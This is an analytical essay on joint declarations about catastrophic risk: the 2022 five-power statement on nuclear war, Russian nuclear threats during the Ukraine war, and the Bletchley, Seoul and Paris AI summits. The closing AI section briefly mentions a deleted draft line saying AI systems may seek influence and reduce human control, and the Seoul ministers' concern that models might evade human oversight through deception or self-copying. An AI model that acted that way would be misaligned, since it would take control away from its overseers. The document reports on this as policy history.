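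### The last two holdouts

Oliver Meier wrote in *Why non-nuclear weapon states attach importance to a P5 affirmation* (2021) that by December only Britain and France were blocking a joint affirmation of the sentence. Their officials rarely defended this position in public, but according to Meier they argued in private that the sentence would undercut their deterrents, or that it was meaningless because Russia and China could not be trusted. French doctrine also allows a nuclear strike on an aggressor as a "final warning", which is hard to reconcile with a promise that nuclear war must never be fought.

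The European Leadership Network heard two other arguments from British and French officials. Some said the sentence was already implicit in their policies and need not be said, while others feared it would bring pressure for changes they didn't want. The two arguments are compatible, because critics can quote the sentence to press for changes even if it leaves a government's policy as it was.

Britain and France might have done better to explain themselves openly. Everyone could see that they hadn't endorsed the sentence, but most governments had to guess why. Meier thought that countries without nuclear weapons saw the refusal as a sign of how far British and French strategic thinking had drifted from theirs. He also warned that the refusal might give China and India an excuse to abandon their policies of not using nuclear weapons first.

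In December 2021 members of the European Leadership Network wrote privately to the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The network, NTI and others also ran an online campaign, for which Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, recorded a video. According to the network's *Impact case study*, its director, Adam Thomson, said afterwards that this work had "made a real impact", especially in France, though he was judging his own organisation. British and French diplomats also had a more immediate reason to give way, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members were about to meet in New York, where Britain and France would have had to defend being the last to refuse.

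### Paris, and a conference that didn't meet

France had coordinated talks among the five powers for eighteen months. *Déclaration de la France en tant que coordinatrice du format P5* (Hwang, 2022) reports that senior officials met in Paris on 2 and 3 December 2021 and adopted their first joint communiqué in many years. They also finished a working paper on strategic risks and a new edition of a shared glossary of nuclear terms.

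Russia and China have both claimed credit for the leaders' statement that followed. TASS's *Joint statement of five nuclear powers' leaders initiated by Russia* quotes Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, as saying that the five had drawn it up "on our initiative". Fu said that China had nudged the others towards the 1985 sentence and pushed for the passage on targeting, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2022). Both may be right, since Russia had revived the idea in 2018 as a statement with Washington, while Fu was asking all five powers for it by 2019.

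The five had planned to publish the statement when the treaty's review conference opened on 4 January 2022. The conference, normally held every five years, had been due in 2020. When Covid-19 forced another postponement, they published the statement anyway on 3 January. Zakharova said it was important enough to stand on its own.

Washington and Moscow were also preparing for 10 January talks on European security, after Russia had massed troops near Ukraine. The five could have shelved the statement over the crisis. But they had already worked hard to agree on it, and withdrawing at the last moment would have sent a much worse signal than never joining.

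### What the five leaders signed

The five governments took more care over publication than Washington and Moscow had in 1985, when the two issued different English texts. The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), which Gittings reprinted, has the same wording as Beijing Review's *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022).

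| Subject | Geneva, 1985 | Five powers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cannot be won and must never be fought | The same |
| Other war between the parties | Important to prevent, "whether nuclear or conventional" | Avoiding war is a foremost responsibility |
| Purpose of nuclear weapons | Nothing | Defence, deterring aggression, preventing war |
| Military superiority | A promise not to seek it | Nothing |
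| Arms reductions | The principle of 50% cuts, and the treaty duty to negotiate | The treaty duty to negotiate |
| Targeting | Nothing | No weapons targeted at any state |

The leaders began by calling "the avoidance of war between Nuclear-Weapon States" one of their foremost responsibilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "Nuclear-Weapon States" means only the five, which excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The leaders also did not renounce war against countries without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine, which Russia invaded the next month.

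The five leaders then affirmed the 1985 sentence and added that nuclear weapons, while they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". This addition probably made the sentence acceptable to Britain and France, which had reportedly considered a longer version with caveats. Because "aggression" includes conventional attacks, the leaders could keep the threat to answer a conventional invasion with a nuclear strike and describe it as defensive. They would have given up that threat if they had agreed that the weapons should deter only nuclear attack.

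In the French version that Hwang read out, the weapons must serve "à des fins défensives, de dissuasion et de prévention de la guerre". *Dissuasion* is the ordinary French term for nuclear deterrence, and it has no object here, so the French text doesn't specify what the weapons should deter. This slight difference suits a government that prefers to keep its adversaries uncertain.

Gittings objected that the addition exposes a contradiction. If a nuclear war must never be fought, he argued, the threat behind deterrence is either a bluff or a real threat to do something that must never happen. Ford worried about the same contradiction, but because he wanted the threat to remain believable. The leaders simply affirmed both deterrence and the principle that nuclear war must never be fought, as Reagan had in 1984.

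In the passage on disarmament, the five reaffirmed treaty obligations they already had. Still, Gittings pointed out that the passage is fuller than its counterpart in the foreign ministers' statement of March 2020. The ministers had mentioned negotiations on "nuclear disarmament", while the leaders quoted the treaty's whole duty, including ending the arms race "at an early date", though they set no date. They also said they wanted to create "a security environment more conducive to progress on disarmament", a phrase close to the name of an American initiative of 2018. Critics of that initiative saw it as a way to put off disarmament until relations improved.

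The leaders repeated earlier assurances that none of their weapons were "targeted at each other or at any other State". This is the most specific claim in the statement and among the hardest to check, since no outsider can inspect the coordinates in a missile's computer and a crew can change them quickly. It may reduce the danger from an accidental launch, but it doesn't limit deliberate ones.

The leaders also promised to seek ways to "prevent an arms race that would benefit none and endanger all". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, responded that the five were already in an arms race, so it was rather late to prevent one. The statement doesn't limit the number of nuclear weapons, mention the treaty banning nuclear tests, or ban first use, which only China of the five had renounced. The five also left out the old promise not to seek superiority, and so avoided having to say whether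 American missile defences or China's new missile silos would break it.

### The same words with different comments

Zakharova said that the statement ruled out any war between nuclear-armed states, "whether nuclear or conventional", a phrase from the 1985 text that does not appear in the new one. She called such a war "inadmissible", Gorbachev's word from before Geneva, and hoped the statement would lead to control over offensive and defensive arms together, which would cover American missile defences. She also drew attention to the promise to respect each other's "security interests and concerns". Russia had set out its own concerns in December, in draft agreements that it wanted the United States and NATO to sign.

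Fu praised the statement as self-restraint by the five. At the same briefing on 4 January, China asked the others for a firm promise not to use nuclear weapons first, according to SHINE's *China calls on Big 5 to make firm commitment on no-first-use*. Common Dreams (2022) reported that China also said it would keep modernising its arsenal and that the United States and Russia should reduce theirs. France stressed the five powers' commitment to arms control and disarmament, according to TVC News.

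The differences among these comments are less dangerous than those between the American and Soviet readings of the 1972 principles. Each government emphasised what it liked, but no one could reasonably think that China had accepted American missile defences or that France had renounced first use. Zakharova's reading was the most ambitious, and it gave other governments a Russian statement to quote if Russia ever attacked a nuclear power with conventional weapons.

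### From two speakers to five

The 2022 statement covered all ten pairs among the five governments at once, including Washington and Beijing. Each government could now quote the sentence to any of the others as that government's own words, and none could still claim that it concerned only the two Cold War superpowers.

But more signatories also mean more chances that one is insincere. In the restraint game with the original payoffs, a government needs to be 75% confident that its rival will hold back. Suppose it is 90% confident in each of the other signatories. With one rival, it shows restraint. With four, if any one of them could ruin the outcome by racing and each one's sincerity is independent of the others', it is only about 66% confident that all four are sincere (0.9 to the fourth power), so it races. This overstates the problem, since Britain hardly worries about the French arsenal.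 But Washington has to consider both Russia and China, and its confidence that both are sincere would be 81%, which is above the threshold but much closer to it than 90%.

The five were also speaking to the treaty's other members, which had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons while the five promised to negotiate disarmament. SIPRI thought one motive was to placate these countries, whose frustration might weaken support for the treaty. Gittings suspected the five also wanted to counter the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a complete ban that took effect in January 2021 and that none of them had joined. The five had jointly condemned it in 2018.

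The timing supports both explanations, and it gave each of the five a reason to discount the others' words as conference diplomacy. The words may still have had an effect. Meier observed that many non-nuclear states connect the sentence with what Reagan said next in 1984, when he asked whether it would be better to do away with the weapons entirely. To them, signing it was a step towards disarmament. Gittings pointed out that any interviewer could now ask a defence minister how the sentence fitted with being prepared to use nuclear weapons, which was roughly what London and Paris had feared. But the press had paid the statement little attention, and he wondered whether anyone would ask.

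### First reactions

Many of the campaigners welcomed the statement but asked for more. Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, called it an important foundation and urged leaders to strengthen safeguards against mistaken launches and to negotiate a successor to New START. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president who chaired The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called it "a small step" on its own. Germany's Foreign Ministry also welcomed it and asked for concrete steps towards disarmament.

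Critics most often objected that all five governments were improving their arsenals. In AFP's *World powers make rare pledge to prevent nuclear weapons spread* (2022), Jean-Marie Collin of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said that this "totally undermines" the declaration. The United States alone planned to spend $634 billion on its nuclear forces between 2021 and 2030, according to Common Dreams. Kate Hudson, who led Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, questioned the commitment to existing treaties. In *Action not just words* (2022), she pointed out that Trump had abandoned several and Biden had not restored them.

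SIPRI expected the five powers' statement to matter less than the one Reagan and Gorbachev issued in 1985 alongside a list of practical proposals, when nuclear negotiations were already under way. That seems right, although the 1985 sentence may owe much of its reputation to the treaties that followed. SIPRI still recommended taking the five powers at their word and arguing about what the sentence required of them, starting with no first use.

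Jennifer Knox, an analyst at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War* (2022) that, with tensions rising over Ukraine, the pledge seemed "ominous rather than reassuring".

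## The five-power statement during the war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, 52 days after the five leaders published their statement. Russia made nuclear threats during the war, while three other signatories, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, armed Ukraine.

The statement's wording covered only war among the five powers, so Russia's invasion of Ukraine didn't breach it. Russia's nuclear threats are harder to judge because the leaders had endorsed deterrence. A threat contradicted the statement only if its purpose was something other than defence, deterring aggression or preventing war.

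### Russian signals from 2022 to 2024

On the morning of the invasion, Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history. On 27 February he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. He was discouraging other countries from helping the victim of an invasion, which is hard to describe as defensive. But he could say that he was also deterring a NATO attack on Russia. The five powers hadn't agreed on how to identify the aggressor, so the clause on defensive purposes gave Putin an answer to his critics.

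In late April Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told the West not to underestimate the risk of nuclear conflict. Days later Vladimir Yermakov, the ministry's head of nuclear non-proliferation, urged all nuclear powers to keep to the logic of the January statement, according to The Business Standard's *Russia says risks of nuclear war must be kept to minimum*. Lavrov's warning was consistent with the statement's promise to avoid nuclear war, though he presumably also hoped to frighten governments that were sending Ukraine weapons.

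Putin came closest to contradicting the statement in September 2022, after Ukraine had driven his army out of most of the Kharkiv region. On 21 September he said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" if anyone threatened its territorial integrity. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, noted that this went beyond the conditions for nuclear use that Russia had set out before. On 30 September he signed treaties annexing four Ukrainian regions and declared that an attack on them would be an attack on Russia. Together, the two speeches implied that Ukraine might face a nuclear strike for retaking its own towns. Such a threat is defensive only if the annexations are valid, and 143 members of the UN General Assembly voted in October to reject them.

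On 23 October Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defence minister, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. UN inspectors visited three sites and found no sign of one. Western officials feared that Moscow wanted a pretext for escalation. On 26 October Russian forces held their annual nuclear exercise and practised retaliating for a nuclear strike. NATO was holding its own nuclear exercise that week, and rehearsing retaliation is consistent with deterrence. The false accusation was more alarming, but nothing the five leaders had agreed on covered it.

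In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, hoping to discourage American aid to Ukraine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Russia kept to the treaty's limits, but the suspension conflicted with a less famous passage of the January 2022 statement, in which the leaders stressed the importance of "preserving and complying with" their arms control agreements. A month later Putin announced that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. The leaders had said nothing about deployments abroad, and Moscow could point to the American nuclear bombs in Europe.

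In February 2024, after Emmanuel Macron declined to rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine, Putin warned "interventionists" that they risked nuclear conflict and "the destruction of civilisation", in *Russian Nuclear Weapons*' translation. That September he announced that Russia would treat a conventional attack on it by any country as a joint attack if a nuclear power had supported that country. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, he was trying to stop the West from letting Ukraine fire longer-range missiles deep into Russia.

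Putin signed Russia's revised nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, two days after news broke that Joe Biden had allowed Ukraine to strike inside Russia with long-range American missiles. The revision allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that posed a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Under the previous doctrine, a conventional attack had to threaten the existence of the state. The five-power statement of 2022 had set no threshold for nuclear use, so Putin could lower Russia's without contradicting it.

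### Who quoted the words

The treaty conference at which the five had planned to publish their statement finally opened in New York on 1 August 2022. The American, British and French foreign ministers called on Russia to stop its nuclear rhetoric and recommit to the statement in words and deeds. Putin said in a message to the conference that nobody could win a nuclear war. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recall in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference ended without agreement because Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

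Russia went further on 2 November, when its Foreign Ministry declared that it was "strictly and consistently guided" by the 1985 sentence and fully reaffirmed the January statement, according to TASS's *Russia strictly adheres to principle of inadmissibility of nuclear war, MFA says*. The ministry also accused the West of risking a direct clash between nuclear powers. TASS's English translation of the sentence uses "fought", while Meduza's *Russia Ministry of Foreign affairs issues statement on 'prevention of nuclear war'* (2022) uses "unleashed", the verb in the Russian version since 1985.

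The most informative part of the ministry's text was a limit on nuclear use. Russia would consider using nuclear weapons "exclusively" in response to an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or to a conventional attack that put the existence of the state in jeopardy. The text didn't include threats to territorial integrity, so the ministry had in effect withdrawn what Putin added in September. The limit lasted two years, until the 2024 doctrine. Although it was public and precise, Putin seems to have faced few consequences for abandoning it.

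On 4 November Xi Jinping met the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in Beijing. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with German Chancellor Olaf Scholz* (2022), Xi called on other countries to "oppose the threat or use of nuclear weapons" and to advocate "that nuclear wars must not be fought". In opposing threats, Xi went beyond the five-power statement he had signed in January, which had not condemned them.

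Scholz said he and Xi had agreed that Russia would cross a line by using nuclear weapons, according to Michigan Public (2022), but the Chinese account of their talks did not name Russia. Because each government issued its own account, Xi could tell Putin that he had criticised nobody, and Scholz could tell Germans that China had warned Moscow.

Biden and Xi met in Bali ten days later. They "reiterated their agreement that a nuclear war should never be fought" and opposed nuclear use or threats in Ukraine, according to the White House. Bugos (2022), in *G-20 Majority Condemns Russian Nuclear Threats*, calls this a joint statement, but she is quoting an American readout. The next day the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, met Lavrov. China said afterwards that it had noted Russia's recent restatement of the principle and called this "a rational and responsible attitude", although within the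 previous two weeks it had used the principle, in much the same words, to caution Moscow.

The G20 leaders published their Bali declaration on 16 November. In it, "most members" condemned the war, wording that left room for Russia to dissent. The declaration stated without that qualification that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible." At least three diplomats said that the whole declaration was unanimous, according to the Inquirer's *G20 leaders declaration says deplores Russian aggression against Ukraine*. Lavrov, who attended in Putin's place, complained that it was "politicized".

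The G20's 2022 Bali declaration called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", the word Gorbachev had wanted in 1985 and Reagan had replaced. Taken literally, this is far stricter than the five-power statement, because deterrence consists of threats. All five nuclear-weapon states belong to the G20, as does India, and none of them gave up deterrence afterwards. Each presumably took the sentence to refer to other states. The G20 repeated it in New Delhi in 2023.

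### What Washington told Moscow in private

Governments were quoting the statement, but that doesn't mean it changed Russia's behavior. The Biden administration was also warning Moscow directly. On 25 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, disclosed that American officials had privately told the Russians at very high levels of "catastrophic consequences" if they used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. He didn't say publicly what the consequences would be. Sullivan also had confidential conversations with two of Putin's close advisers, Yuri Ushakov and Nikolai Patrushev.

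American fears peaked that autumn. Woodward's *Excerpts From 'War'* reports that intelligence officials raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon from about 5% to 10% and then to 50%. Ukrainian forces were threatening to trap Russian units around Kherson, a city in one of the regions Putin had just annexed. Western agencies had also learned that Russian officials were discussing a nuclear strike, according to Sciutto's *US prepared 'rigorously' for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*. But Kühn's *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (2025) attributes the assessment to only "parts of the U.S. administration", and some officials thought the discussions didn't mean Russia intended to act.

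Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, telephoned Shoigu on 21 October. The Pentagon reported publicly that he had stressed "the importance of maintaining lines of communication". In the transcript that Bob Woodward read to NPR (2024), Austin was much blunter and began, "We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine." According to Woodward, Austin then warned that the United States would reconsider all the restraints it had observed in the war.

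The top American and Russian generals spoke on 24 October. On 14 November William Burns, the CIA director, met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, in Ankara. Washington also asked China and India to press Moscow.

Secrecy spared Putin a public humiliation. It also helped Biden, because a detailed public threat would have committed him to a particular response or revealed what he had ruled out. He had told his advisers that he would not respond with nuclear weapons if Russia used them on the battlefield in Ukraine. The options his officials prepared ranged from a harmless warning shot to a conventional strike inside Russia, which Biden feared could lead to a third world war. Macron, by contrast, said publicly on 13 October that France would not respond with nuclear weapons.

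### Three explanations for Russian restraint

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. There are at least three possible explanations, and they imply different times at which Russian officials would have softened their language.

| Explanation | When Russia should soften its threats |
|---|---|
| The five-power statement was empty | When the fighting goes better, whatever anyone says about the statement |
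| The statement gave other governments a standard that made threats costlier | After other governments invoke the standard, especially partners such as China |
| Private warnings and military risk restrained Russia | After direct warnings, or when nuclear use looks less useful |

CSIS's *The Long Shadow*, which draws on a study of nearly 450 public statements and other items, found that Moscow increased its threats after battlefield setbacks and that Russian officials were at times receptive to outside pressure. The increase in threats is what one would expect if the five-power statement was empty, although a government restrained by military risk might behave the same way. The officials' receptiveness suggests that outsiders had some influence, but the pressure could have been public or private.

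The order of events in autumn 2022 helps a little in explaining why Moscow toned down its rhetoric. Austin and Shoigu spoke on 21 and 23 October. On 27 October Putin denied having made any nuclear threats and said that using nuclear weapons in Ukraine would make no political or military sense. The Foreign Ministry issued its reaffirmation on 2 November, and by 6 November ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 6* (2022) judged that Kremlin officials were collectively toning down their rhetoric. Xi met Scholz two days after the reaffirmation and the Bali declaration came two weeks after it, so neither can have caused the change. Beijing may have given Moscow the same message privately before then.

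The military danger was also fading. On 9 November Russia announced that it would withdraw from Kherson, and it got most of its troops out. Its commanders had probably been preparing for weeks. The withdrawal removed the situation that had worried Washington most, and would have done so even if nobody had published or said anything.

American officials told Jim Sciutto, a CNN journalist, that the public statements by Xi and by Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi had helped, but one admitted, "I can't demonstrate this positively." Officials never saw Russia preparing its nuclear forces for a strike, though they weren't sure they would have noticed preparations for a small one.

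The fact that Russia did not use nuclear weapons is only weak evidence for any particular explanation of its restraint. Suppose there was a 50% chance, as estimated, that Russia would use them if nothing restrained it, and that some explanation, such as Austin's warning, implies it was certain not to. Non-use then only doubles the odds of that explanation against the view that nothing restrained Russia. If the unrestrained risk was 5%, non-use multiplies those odds by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

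Private warnings and military risk probably explain most of what happened that autumn. They match the timing, and they gave Putin concrete reasons to hold back, whereas breaking the statement would have brought him mainly criticism. But Russian officials kept repeating the statement, and Putin bothered to deny making threats he had made on television, which would be odd if the statement had been worthless to everyone. It seems to have affected how Russia talked about nuclear weapons, at least for a while, without much effect on what Russia was prepared to do.

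The five-power statement did not deter Putin from making nuclear threats. In *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, Desyatnikov (2026) argues that Russian warnings limited Biden's military support for Ukraine and stopped working only in late 2025, when they failed to intimidate Donald Trump. If so, Putin gained far more from the threats than he lost by contradicting a statement he had signed.

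### Arsenals and treaties by late 2026

The five leaders had also promised to seek ways to prevent an arms race. SIPRI estimated that China had about 350 warheads at the start of 2022 and at least 600 three years later. China still has far fewer than Russia or the United States and argues that they must make cuts first. In Washington, the growth became a reason not to renew old limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 4 February 2026 that real arms control was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing" stockpile (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

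New START, which had limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired the next day. The previous September, Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did too. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty lapsed, he said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The following day, a Chinese ambassador said that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

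Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old treaty limits for as long as the United States did. He said he had "reasons to believe" that Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. The two largest nuclear powers may therefore both be showing restraint, but only Russia has promised to, and its promise is conditional. Each has to guess what the other will do, without the treaty's inspections to check. A two-line joint statement could have removed some of that doubt.

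Nuclear testing has become another source of suspicion. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War, his new name for the Pentagon, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, and that nobody could tell whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. The vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify which he meant.

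American officials have since accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, while China maintains that it honours its moratorium. On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026). The five powers' statement did not mention testing, so neither Trump's order nor a Chinese test would have contradicted it directly, though either would be hard to reconcile with a promise to prevent an arms race.

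The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members met in New York in April and May 2026 and failed to agree for the third conference in a row. The immediate obstacle was Iran, which American and Israeli forces had attacked in February. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talk of disarmament.

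Libby Flatoff and Daryl Kimball report that the five powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the drafts. The last draft kept the 1985 sentence but dropped earlier passages on no first use, a successor to New START and human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept that draft. The sentence was still uncontroversial after four years of war, probably because accepting it committed nobody to anything specific.

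In August 2026, six months after New START expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow and Washington were not discussing arms control and that Russia saw no point in further proposals. On 28 September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi repeated the 1985 sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. As of December, no negotiations had begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

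## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the AI summits after it

Governments that wanted to make a joint statement about the dangers of artificial intelligence had no existing wording to repeat. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, set out to give them a shared text at the AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and China were among them, and so publicly agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

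### From the draft to the final text

Britain announced its objectives for the summit in September and then sent a draft declaration to the countries attending. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) described a version dated 16 October and reported that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The governments therefore had time to react to a single draft before they met, unlike the delegations at Geneva in 1985.

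*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is milder than the draft in several places.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" |
| Control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
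| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
| The most powerful systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

The negotiators kept the word "catastrophic" but removed the passage saying that AI systems themselves might try to gain influence. They replaced it with "issues of control" relating to alignment, which means whether a system does what people intended. Specialists would still recognise the worry about machines that resist control. But a government that considered such machines science fiction could also accept the new wording, because an ordinary malfunction is an unintended issue of control too. It isn't clear who asked for the change.

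### Ministers more than leaders

Few heads of government came to Bletchley. Joe Biden, the German chancellor Olaf Scholz and the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau planned to stay away, according to Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023). VOA (2023) published a photograph of the digital ministers who attended on 1 November, the day the countries agreed the text. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China.

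The declaration ends with a list of "countries represented" and names no individual, so it is better described as a declaration by governments, unlike the statements that Reagan and Gorbachev made as leaders in 1985 and the five leaders made in 2022. This matters little for common knowledge, since everyone could read that Washington and Beijing had endorsed the same words. It matters more for audience costs, because neither Biden nor Xi Jinping would have looked personally inconsistent if his government ignored words he hadn't spoken himself.

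A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes the participants as "world leaders" representing ten countries and the European Union, together with the heads of AI companies, though Australia sent its deputy prime minister and the United States its vice president, Kamala Harris. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test advanced models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and planned to share the results where they safely could. China was not a party to the statement, and the governments intended to work with others that had "aligned interests".

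Reports conflict on whether China took part that day. *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023), an AFP story in the Jordan Times, reported that Britain had not invited China to the more sensitive sessions. Oliver Dowden, Sunak's deputy, had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some of them, according to Fortune (2023). But *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places Wu in the closed meetings of government leaders and notes that nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. If so, the people in the room knew that China was there, while newspaper readers believed it was not. By contrast, anyone could check that China had endorsed the declaration.

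### What the governments agreed was possible

The declaration concerns "frontier" AI, which the governments defined as highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In their strongest sentence, they wrote that these models' most significant capabilities have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm presumably means misuse, such as using AI to build a biological weapon. Unintentional harm includes accidents and perhaps systems that escape control, though the governments didn't spell this out.

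The sentence made it common knowledge that these governments had jointly called such harm possible. They did not agree on how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen or what would count as a catastrophe. They also did not accept any limit on what companies or armies could build.

Governments that disagree about whether strict safeguards are worthwhile can both honestly sign a sentence about "potential" harm. Suppose the safeguards would cost a government 1 unit and prevent a catastrophe that would cost it 200. They are worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. Government A puts the chance at 5%, so it expects to lose 10 units without safeguards and wants them. Government B puts the chance at 0.1%, expects to lose only 0.2, and doesn't want them. After both sign, A knows that B's estimate isn't zero, but it still can't tell whether B will show restraint.

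The declaration's promises of action are weaker than its warning. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, qualifying the only verb that would require much of them. They used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in about a thousand words. They also agreed to build "respective" policies, meaning each country would write its own.

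The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration admitted that they did not fully understand what the most advanced models could do. A rival government that signed it can't easily claim later to have everything under control.

Britain published a bolder account of the discussions on its own, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). According to the summary, participants considered "loss of control" a particularly pressing danger. That phrase doesn't appear in the joint text. Some participants suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before releasing them, or that governments should test models while companies were still training them. Participants left these ideas for future summits. The summary doesn't identify who proposed them, and China and the United States hadn't adopted its wording, so nobody could quote it to them as a commitment.

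### The science report and the safety institutes

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the writing, with advice from experts representing the participating countries. Britain originally planned an annual summary of existing research, with no new experiments.

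Bengio's team released an interim version before the Seoul summit of May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* a week before the Paris summit of February 2025. The report is probably the most useful result of the Bletchley summit, because it addresses the question the declaration left open. Governments that read the same evidence may still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but each knows what evidence the others have had the chance to read.

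The declaration's role in creating national safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, is less clear. Britain launched its institute at the summit and the United States announced one the same week. Both governments must have made their plans before 1 November, so the declaration can't have caused them, though the summit may have given officials a deadline. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed that their institutes would cooperate as a network, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

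The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute, wrote that the relationships and trust built around Bletchley were arguably as important as the commitments. Many of the ministers there were the first in their countries to hold a digital portfolio. These relationships are hard to measure and can weaken when the people involved change jobs.

### Sharper words in Seoul, without China

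Milligan and Deutsch had reported that Britain wanted follow-up meetings every six months. Only the Seoul summit kept to that schedule. The Paris summit came nine months after Seoul, and the New Delhi summit a year after Paris.

The summits produced the following main texts.

| Text | Who endorsed it | United States | China | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" |
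| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "severe risks" | Evading "human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |

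On 21 May 2024, leaders in Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They didn't mention catastrophe, but they promised to "promote democratic values", which the Chinese government might have found awkward to sign.

The ministers who met the next day were much more specific. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or if it had the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example through manipulation, deception or copying itself without permission. The second risk was close to the claim about AI systems seeking influence that negotiators had removed before Bletchley. The ministers also wanted to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation,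 and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

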